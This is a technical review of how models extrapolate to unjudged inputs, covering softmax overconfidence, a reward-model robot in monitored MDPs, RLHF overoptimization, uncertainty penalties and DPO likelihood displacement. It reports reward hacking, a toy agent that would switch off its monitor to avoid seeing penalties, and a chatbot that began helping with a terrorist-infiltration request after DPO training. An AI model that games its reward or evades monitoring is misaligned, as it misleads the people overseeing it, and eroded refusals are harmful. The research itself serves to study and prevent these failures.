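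Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unusual inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches of objects. They measured how unusual each test set was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. As the inputs became more unusual, the networks' outputs moved closer to one constant answer, which was roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

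Kang and colleagues trace the drift toward a constant guess to how signals pass through the network. Training tunes each layer to respond to patterns common in the training pictures. A strange picture contains fewer of these patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Each layer also adds fixed numbers, called biases, that do not depend on the input. When the signal is weak, the biases largely determine the output, and in trained networks that output comes close to the best single guess to give for every picture.

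The cat-and-dog scores also illustrate this. Let α now stand for the strength of the signal that reaches the last layer, and suppose a familiar cat produces a strength of 20 and a confidence of 99.8%. A strange picture with a strength of 2 gets scores of 1.3 and 0.6, and a confidence of 67%. With no signal, only the constants 0.3 and 0.2 remain, and the confidence is 52.5%. If 52.5% of the training pictures showed cats, that is the right confidence for a picture the model can't see. The same equations can therefore raise or lower confidence, because brightening a picture strengthens the signal and removing its familiar patterns weakens it.

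Whether a constant guess is cautious depends on the training data. If 98% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, a classifier that drifted toward the constant would drift toward 98% confidence in "healthy". Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a wildly wrong output because it arouses less suspicion.

Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a model abstain. They trained a network to predict the reward for each of its options, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. A network whose predictions drift toward these averages will therefore abstain. The network abstained more often as the pictures became stranger, although its training had included no strange pictures. An ordinary classifier,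 trained only to name the right class, never abstained and scored lower on the strange pictures.

The drift toward the constant has known exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier strengthened the signal and moved the classifier's outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but guessed older ages when they added speckles, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A strange input can contain a familiar pattern by accident, in which case the signal does not shrink.

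### When each result applies

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already explained much of the apparent conflict. In simple examples with two input numbers, the obvious way to get far from the data is to make the numbers larger, which is the case the theorem covers. Real pictures that are far from the data usually have different content at ordinary brightness. On these, a deep network acts as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its classes. To check this, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and showed it about 100 million random pictures of the same size. The pictures with the highest confidence all had features that looked somewhat like digits.

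The same study examined why confidence fails to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. Each network was trained on one of five image collections and had to distinguish its pictures from those in the other four. The average AUROC was 0.884, where 1 is perfect separation. The researchers attributed 0.042 of the shortfall to unfamiliar pictures falling in regions where softmax confidence is high, a figure that includes the effect of ambiguous training pictures. They attributed the other 0.074 to *feature overlap*, where the last layer represents a familiar and an unfamiliar picture in the same way, so no adjustment to the final scores can tell them apart. Networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs scored 0.995, though on a different and possibly easier set of tests.

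Extreme and realistic inputs are therefore separate problems, as later attempted remedies confirm. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) added an estimate of how likely a picture is to be of the kind the classifier was trained on. As that likelihood falls, the classifier's probabilities move toward a uniform guess, and they proved that far from the training data its confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that, with two classes, averaging over many plausible settings of a network's weights keeps confidence far from the data below a limit that is less than 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that this limit can still be too high.

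Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the square of the signal, so it eventually outgrows all the others. They compared several methods by setting each one to accept 95% of familiar pictures and counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

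| Method | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Other image collections and ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Training for low confidence on other pictures | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Estimate of how familiar the signal is | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with squared signal | 0% | 6.0% |

Training a classifier to give low confidence on other pictures helped greatly on the more realistic test but not at all on the extreme one. Estimating how familiar each input was solved the extreme test, but the classifier still accepted over a third of the pictures in the more realistic one. A mathematical guarantee about distant inputs is therefore weak evidence of how a deployed classifier will handle the pictures it is likely to receive.

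### How far the results carry over to language models

The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, which cannot be scaled up. Most language models also use *layer normalization*, which rescales the signal inside the network to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the scores within limits however extreme the input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a similar result for idealized, infinitely wide networks with at least one such layer.

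Normalization seems to matter more here than the choice of unit. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network without normalization on x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Its output also kept growing in a nearly straight line, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. But limited scores can still produce extreme confidence, since a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

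The evidence that language models drift toward a constant is thin. Kang and colleagues included one text dataset, in which DistilBERT, a small language model, classified Amazon reviews by unfamiliar users. Its outputs moved toward the constant, but the researchers had kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may explain part of the movement. Labeling a review is also much simpler than writing an answer, and a model that writes answers may make a different kind of blind guess when it cannot answer a question.

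Feature overlap may be the more relevant lesson from image classifiers. A question about an invented person uses the same words and grammar as one about a real person, so a language model could represent the two similarly and answer both with equal confidence.

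## A plant-watering robot rewarded in only half of the room

A household robot that learns from its owner's reactions gets no feedback while the owner is out. If it spills water then, the spill is just as unwelcome, but the robot receives no penalty, and the floor may dry before anyone comes home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a robot to introduce a form of reinforcement learning in which every action has a reward but the agent sees only some of them.

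Situations in which nobody watches the robot are unjudged inputs. Researchers who simulate a robot know every hidden reward, so they can check how well the robot extrapolates, whereas a court cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done. In one simulated room, a robot watered plants correctly where it had never received a reward, but in another, a robot trained the same way watered cacti it should have left alone.

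### Rewards the agent cannot see

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the agent observes a state before each action, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₙ is the nth reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *monitored* MDP adds a monitor, such as a person or a moisture sensor, that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent may be able to turn the monitor on, sometimes with a penalty. When the monitor is off, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward observed" and is different from a reward of 0. The hidden reward still counts toward the total the agent is supposed to maximize.

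Treating an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 can make an agent prefer the worse of two options. Suppose an agent can walk between places A and B, or between B and C. A round trip between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and 1, for a total of 0, so it is the better choice. If the agent can switch the monitor off without penalty, it can avoid observing the −10 and observe only the 2. It would then count the trip between A and B as earning 2 and prefer it to the better trip.

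The agent could instead learn only from steps where the reward is visible. When Parisi and colleagues tried this in small grids, the agent requested monitoring at every step, despite a penalty of 0.2 per request. In a grid where a button controlled the monitor, the agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had learned nothing about those situations.

Their solution was a reward model like the one in RLHF, but trained on the visible rewards. Its predictions replace the hidden rewards. They proved that this leads to the best policy in a world with finitely many states and actions if the agent can keep returning to every state, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible at least some of the time.

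The last condition fails if nobody ever watches the robot in one half of a room. Two tasks are *indistinguishable* if they differ only in rewards that the agent can never see. A task is *solvable* if a single policy is the best one for every task indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable task is *hopeless* if any policy could be the best.

If a room has a dry plant in one corner and the monitor is sometimes on there, the robot can learn whether to water the plant, and the task is solvable. If the monitor works everywhere except that corner, the task is unsolvable, because the robot's data would be the same whether the reward for watering the plant were 1 or -1. If the monitor is never on anywhere, the task is hopeless. "Unsolvable" means that the robot cannot tell from its data which policy is best, although it may still find that policy.

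Hidden rewards also remove a correction that reinforcement learning normally relies on. An agent that overestimates an action's reward will try it, get a low reward and lower its estimate. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin farther away. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which is penalized. If the agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, it will take the small one every time, and its estimate will never fall.

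### From one half of the room to the other

These small worlds have so few states that an agent can keep a separate reward estimate for each one. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) built a larger world in which the agent has to generalize. Their simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants in random positions. Each episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the robot can move one cell, stay put or water. The reward is 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet plant and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The plants start dry, and at each step there is a 5% chance that one of them becomes drier.

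The grid has about 4 × 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table, so the researchers used two neural networks. They trained the first, the reward model, only on steps with a visible reward. The second estimated the total future reward of each action, using the reward model's predictions in place of the actual rewards.

In a first test, the robot could ask for monitoring at any step, which reduced its reward by 0.2. With the reward model, it soon learned to water well and stopped asking, and its total reward came close to the best possible. A robot that counted hidden rewards as 0 never stopped asking, because watering a dry plant counted as 0.8 with the monitor on and 0 with it off. A robot that ignored hidden rewards asked whenever it watered.

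In the main test, the robot could not control the monitor, which was always on in the left half of the room and always off in the right half. The reward model therefore learned only from the left. The robot still watered plants properly on both sides and earned almost the same reward on each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the slight difference to the walls, which make some positions on the left look different from those on the right. A robot trained with hidden rewards counted as 0 neglected the plants on the right and often spilled water. When training ignored hidden rewards instead, the robot watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

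The reward model's average squared error in the right half was 1.004 times its error in the left half, so its predictions were about as accurate where it had no feedback. Calculating this ratio requires the true rewards on the right, which the researchers had because they wrote the simulation.

By the definition above, this task is unsolvable. A room where the plants on the right should stay dry would have produced the same training data, and the robot would have watered them anyway. The robot succeeded because its design suited the actual room. Its view is always centered on itself, so watering a dry plant looks much the same on either side. The reward model's input also doesn't show whether the monitor is on, so the model cannot learn a different rule for unmonitored plants.

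### Why the robot watered the cacti

The next room had four ordinary plants in each half and four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty because the right half was unmonitored. It watered the cacti at about the same rate as the ordinary plants.

The robot could tell a cactus from an ordinary plant because the simulation describes each cell's contents with three numbers: [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant, [0, 1, 1] for a cactus and [0, 0, 0] for bare floor. But the training data included only the results of watering an ordinary plant or the floor, and many rules fit those results.

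To see why, suppose the reward for watering something dry were a weighted sum of the three numbers, starting from −0.2 for the floor. Each row below is a set of weights that fits everything the robot observed:

| Weights on the three numbers | Floor | Ordinary plant | Cactus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0, 0 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1.2, 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1.2, −2 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |

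The last row gives the true reward for a cactus, but the observations give no reason to prefer it to the others. Staying put earns 0, so a robot that follows the second or third row will water cacti. Training often favors small weights, and the second row has the smallest weights that fit the observations (measured by the sum of their squares). The actual reward model is a neural network, which can represent far more complicated rules, so even more rules fit.

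A gardener would know to leave the cacti alone, but the robot's data doesn't contain that knowledge. In effect, the robot assumed in the half-room test that a plant's position doesn't matter, which was true, and in the cactus test that cacti should be treated like other plants, which was false. Nothing in the data from the left half distinguishes the good assumption from the bad one.

The error ratio in the cactus room was about 2 billion. It mostly reflects how accurate the reward model was on the left, where its error was almost 0, rather than how wrong the robot was about cacti. The ratio keeps growing as the model improves on the left, even if its predictions for cacti stay the same. The researchers also report a margin of error more than 30,000 times as large as the ratio.

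### Plants the robot had never seen

The third room was a botanical garden. Its left half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could learn that watering a cactus is bad. Its right half contained ordinary plants, cacti and four novel plants. The robot had never received feedback on the combinations of the three numbers that described these novel plants.

The weighted sum is useful here too. The data now require a reward of 1 for an ordinary plant and −1 for a cactus, and the smallest weights that fit are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. This table compares the resulting predictions with how often the robot watered each novel plant, averaged over 30 training runs:

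| Novel plant | Reward predicted by the weighted sum | Waterings per episode |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 0.87 | 4.01 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0.00 |

The simple rule predicts the pattern well. The robot watered the novel plants that were more like ordinary plants than like cacti. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated [1, 0, 0] as a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus.

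The robot watered the super-plant 4.01 times per episode and ordinary plants in the monitored half 3.28 times, but the 95% interval for the super-plant runs from 0.81 to 8.02, so the data do not establish that the robot favored it. Such a wide interval suggests that the runs differed greatly. For example, if the robot had watered the super-plant 24 times per episode in five of the 30 runs and never in the others, the average would be 4 and the interval would be similarly wide. Robots with the same training data may therefore have treated the new plant in opposite ways.

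The researchers do not say whether the novel plants need water, so the test measures how readily the robot acts without feedback but cannot show how often it was wrong.

### Planning for the worst k of N

If training runs disagree about a new plant, the robot can use the disagreement as a reason for caution. Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted a method from Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*. It works as follows:

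1. Train 500 reward models on the data from the monitored half, each from a different random starting point.
2. Draw N of them at random and average the k lowest predictions of the reward for each action.
3. Repeat the draw many times, and average the results.
4. Train the policy on these averages instead of on one model's predictions.

Suppose ten models predict the reward for watering a familiar dry plant, and all their predictions lie between 0.97 and 1.03. Even the lowest is well above 0, so the robot waters the plant. For an unfamiliar plant, their predictions might be 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3, −0.9 and −1.4. The average is 0.55, so a robot that uses the average waters the plant. The lowest five average −0.36 and the lowest is −1.4, so a robot that uses either of those values leaves the plant alone.

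The models did agree closely about ordinary plants and cacti in the garden, and their predictions for novel plants were more spread out. These are the average waterings per episode:

| | One reward model | All 10 of 10 | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
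| Novel plant [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel plant [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Planning for the worst cut the robot's watering of the super-plant to about a fifth of its earlier level, while the robot watered ordinary plants more than before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the increase to using a group of models, which is often more accurate than a single one. Using a group also accounted for most of the drop in super-plant watering, since averaging ten models without any pessimism reduced it from 4.01 to 1.23.

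The "fifth" is less certain than it looks. The researchers give the ratio for the worst 1 of 10 as 0.19, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.20. But if a single model's true figure were 0.81, the low end of its interval, a drop to 0.75 would be almost no change. The more reliable finding is that the cautious robots behaved consistently, with an interval of only 0.69 to 0.80 for the worst 1 of 10.

### What the method assumes

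The method can produce caution only where the models disagree. If all 500 make the same mistake, the lowest prediction is as wrong as the average. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the method's results only for the garden, so we don't know whether it would have stopped the robot from watering cacti in the earlier room.

The robot also needs a safe alternative that the models agree about. *Learning to Be Cautious* illustrates this with handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, naming it wrongly earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25, so asking was better whenever the chance of being right was below 25%. When shown pictures of clothing instead, a policy based on one network asked for help less than 2% of the time. A policy that planned for the worst of 20 networks on each picture asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of handwritten letters. Most of the letters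 it tried to name look like digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked for help on only 2% of new digits, and its accuracy on digits remained high.

The networks made different predictions about which digit a shoe might be, but they all predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, because that reward had never varied. They needed enough data to learn this. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, planning for worse cases no longer made the policy more cautious.

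How often the policy asks for help also depends on how the method picks the worst networks. When the method picked them for the entire clothing collection, the policy asked for help on only 29% of the pictures. A network that gives low predictions for the collection as a whole may still give a high one for a particular shoe.

Finally, the 2021 method assumes that the agent has an accurate model of how the world will respond to its actions, and that only the rewards are uncertain. In training for a simulated driving test, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one brought a penalty. When obstacles appeared on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted the penalty on the road as well. But all the policies had an exact model of how the car would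 move, which would not be available for a real car driving on snow for the first time.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach that needs no ensemble. The agent assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never managed to observe. In the paper's example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to something the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a more valuable treasure. This rule gives the best guarantee in the worst case, but it prevents good extrapolation. In the half-room, the robot would assume a reward of −1 for every step on the right, so it would stay on the left and let the other plants dry out.

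### What a simulated room can show

The experiments show that the same training method can extrapolate almost perfectly in one room and fail in another, with no sign of the problem in the training data. The rooms are simple enough that the cause is clear. The robot in the cactus room was still as skilled at watering, and its reward model was highly accurate wherever it had feedback.

The experiments cannot show how often real tasks resemble the half-room rather than the cactus room. The result depends heavily on the three numbers the researchers chose to describe each plant. If they had described a cactus as [0, 0, 1], which has nothing in common with [1, 1, 0], the smallest-weights rule would have predicted −0.2 for watering it, the same as for the floor, and a robot following that rule would have left the cacti alone. A real robot would have camera images instead of three numbers, and might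 have learned about cacti from other data before it watered a plant.

The simulated monitor also never shows a false reward, while real owners and sensors make mistakes. Even the success in the half-room depended on when training stopped, because the robot's rewards began to fall in both halves after about 5 to 7 million steps. The researchers suspect the networks had become less able to learn.

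## Preference training and the answers nobody compared

The plant-watering robot used a reward model to fill in rewards it could not see. Chatbot developers do the same in RLHF. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of a few answers, then use it to score all the others. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. With either method, people judge almost none of the answers the language model could give, and training can make some of the unjudged answers much more likely.

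### How comparisons become scores

In each pair of answers, a rater has *chosen* one and *rejected* the other. The reward model's training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of this loss:

−log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that the rater prefers the chosen answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

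The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change it. A score also doesn't indicate how well the comparisons support it. A 7 for a familiar kind of answer looks the same as a 7 for an answer unlike any that people compared.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize

average score − β × (drift from the starting model)

The starting model is the language model before this stage. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers the policy writes. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers that people compared, since these usually came from the starting model.

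The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a strange answer 0.1% of the time, so that raters hardly ever see it, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others. The best policy then gives the strange answer 1.2% of the time with β = 2, 13% of the time with β = 1, and 96% of the time with β = 0.5.

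### Rising scores and worsening answers

As training moves the policy away from the starting model, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like those it was trained on. The scores keep rising, but after a while people's opinion of the answers stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's judgments, then trained a policy against the smaller model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, credit this work with establishing that the two models' scores diverge as the policy trains.

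More comparisons of the same kind may not help with overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a *distribution shift*, meaning that the reward model learns from one population of answers and then has to score another. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model that best fits the starting model's answers, which is generally not the one that would best fit the current policy's answers.

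For example, suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length, and is 3 points at 100 words, 4 at 200 and 0 at 400. The starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and in that range longer answers are better. A reward model that can represent only straight lines will learn that longer is better and give its highest scores to the longest answers. More comparisons in the same range, however many, would still produce a rising line.

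The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model would reproduce people's judgments exactly. If one did, training on unlimited data could in principle find it, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so every answer would eventually appear in a comparison. Real datasets are far too small to include every answer.

Ackermann and colleagues propose periodically retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each of two answers, the comparison between them gets 3 × 3 = 9 times the weight. This is the same idea as reweighting released defendants to represent all defendants, and it has the same weakness, because reweighting can't add answers that are missing from the data.

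In a test of the new method, a model with a billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and a gold model judged the summaries. Summaries from ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and those from the new method did so 73.6% of the time.

Reweighting may account for little of the improvement. At each retraining, the researchers also measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original starting model. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, they also raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a comparison a million times as likely under the new policy would count less than 2% more than an ordinary one.

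### Lowering uncertain rewards

Another remedy is to train the policy with less weight on scores that the reward model has little basis for. *RewardUQ* (2026) divides such methods into those that penalize uncertain answers and those that filter them out. Some researchers instead train the reward model to score unfamiliar answers low.

Hahami and colleagues derived one formula that covers several of the penalties. Suppose ten reward models score the same answer, giving ten values of r. The formula replaces them with a single cautious score:

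−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

This is the lowest score an imaginary adversary could reach by shifting weight toward the reward models that give low scores, if the adversary were penalized for the shift. The result approaches the plain average as β grows, and the lowest of the ten values as β shrinks toward zero, as in the strictest version of the robot's worst-case planning. If the values follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

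Suppose eight of the ten reward models score an answer at 5 and two score it at 0. The mean and the variance are both 4:

| β | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −6.00 |

The bell-curve version works well when β is large. When β is small, it can fall far below the lowest score from any of the models. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is more pessimistic than the models' scores justify.

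Caution is also a choice here, because uncertainty alone doesn't imply it. In a second derivation, Hahami and colleagues average over the possible rewards instead of guarding against the worst case, and uncertainty then raises the score. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, it raises the score by as much as the cautious derivation lowers it.

The main text reports no experiments. The theory requires the spread among the reward models to match their actual errors, and ordinary training on comparisons does not ensure this, partly because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice. As with the robot's 500 reward models, the penalty also misses any mistake that all the models share.

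In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty with a single reward model, which predicts a range for each answer's score. They then adjust the ranges on held-out answers with known scores until about 90% of the ranges contain the known score. This is a form of *conformal prediction*. During reinforcement learning, answers with wide ranges have less influence on the policy.

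They illustrate the need for this with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A helpful answer scores 8, and a wordy one full of buzzwords mistakenly scores 20. Many current methods compare each answer with the average of its group, which here is 9. Training therefore pushes the policy slightly away from the helpful answer and strongly toward the wordy one. A wide range around the score of 20 would weaken the push toward the wordy answer.

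In tests on three collections of rated answers, the ranges did identify the more reliable scores. The researchers took the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges and compared their average squared error with that of a random half under an ordinary reward model:

| Collection | Random half | Half with the narrowest ranges |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.383 |
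| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.013 |

The test answers came from the same collections as the training answers. Pan and colleagues state that their method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving good answers. But the experiments they describe test only score prediction, and they leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

The 90% figure is mathematically guaranteed only if the new answer and the held-out ones are *exchangeable*, like cards from one shuffled deck. Answers from a policy that has drifted don't meet this condition. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee, which holds for each answer and not just on average. It also requires the predicted distribution of scores to approach the true one as data accumulate, and the true distribution to have a single peak. They acknowledge that severe drift may make the ranges less reliable.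 The guarantee is therefore weaker for answers that a policy discovers by optimizing than for answers like the judged ones.

Some evidence suggests that lowering uncertain rewards changes behavior, but it comes from much simpler tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds. The method discounts a reward both when the reward model's estimate is uncertain and when the human labels are noisy. The paper's other tests used simulated control tasks, not language models.

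### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a policy that keeps writing new answers for it to score. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both. They started from the best policy for the RLHF objective, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. Solving that relationship for the score gives

score = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + a constant

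The constant is the same for all answers to a query, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where p is an answer's current probability and s its starting probability:

−log σ(β × [log(p_chosen / s_chosen) − log(p_rejected / s_rejected)])

Training adjusts the language model to reduce this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. The model's *implicit reward* for an answer, β log(p/s), measures how much more or less likely that answer has become.

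The loss fixes only the difference between the two answers. Suppose both start at 10%, and consider two ways that training could end:

| | Start | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Rejected answer | 10% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All other answers | 80% | 75% | 98.75% |

In both outcomes, the chosen answer is four times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 in both cases, so it does not favor the first outcome over the second. Yet in the second, the chosen answer is only a tenth as likely as before, and all the probability the pair lost has gone to answers that nobody compared.

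The drift penalty does not rule this out. In RLHF, the penalty applies to every answer the policy writes, but the DPO loss uses the starting model's probabilities for only the two compared answers.

Researchers call a fall in the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer *likelihood displacement*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on DPO's tendency to drive both toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small chatbot from Google. The chatbot at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but it complied after DPO training moved probability away from its refusals.

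### The squeezing effect

If both compared answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely and the lost probability concentrates on the model's most likely answer instead of spreading across all the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses among four answers with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a rater has rejected the last one. Softmax computes these probabilities from a raw score for each answer, called a *logit*. A gradient step of size 2 that lowers the log-probability of answer D adds twice each answer's probability to its logit, then subtracts 2 from D's:

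| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +1.20 | 75% |
| B | 30% | +0.60 | 21% |
| C | 9% | +0.18 | 4% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | −1.98 | 0.05% |

D's probability could fall by only one percentage point, but A's rose by 15. Nearly all of that increase came from B and C, which nobody had rejected. A gained the most because it was already the most likely answer. Nobody had judged A either, so the model is now more confident in it without any evidence that it is right.

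If the rater instead rejects A, the same step lowers A from 60% to 29% and raises B from 30% to 59%. So rejecting a likely answer shifts probability to the alternatives, whereas rejecting a very unlikely one mostly raises the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and in this simple table that would prevent the squeeze. If B were the chosen answer, the two pushes together would add 2 to B's logit, subtract 2 from D's and leave the others unchanged. A's probability would fall to 21% and B's would rise to 76%.

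But a language model writes its answers one token at a time. After the first token where two answers differ, the model chooses each next token in a different context, so the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one no longer cancel. For the rest of the rejected answer, the downward push can act largely on its own, shifting probability toward whatever token the model already favored at each point.

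### Measuring where the probability goes

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how direct preference optimization (DPO) affects a response that is never compared with others. They sampled 500 responses to the question "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot. They used five likely correct responses as the chosen answers and five incorrect ones as the rejected answers, and left out the model's single most likely response. DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. Jian and colleagues do not say whether that response was correct, so the test does not show that the increase did harm.

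In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured larger changes in Pythia-410M, another small language model, after training on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of rejected answers fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85, making them about 350 times as likely.

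Unrelated answers, which were in neither group, fell by 27.55. So, as the squeezing effect predicts, the probability that left the compared pairs went to a few outputs that the model already rated likely, rather than spreading evenly over everything else.

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once that answer is already very unlikely. They compared it with IPO and Cal-DPO, two variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target and not an ever-larger gap. The figures are changes in log-probability, except the first column, which gives the change in the gap between chosen and rejected answers:

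| Method | Gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (their method) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ordinary DPO scores best on the gap, which its loss rewards, and worst on the other two measures. A developer who monitored only the gap would not notice the displacement.

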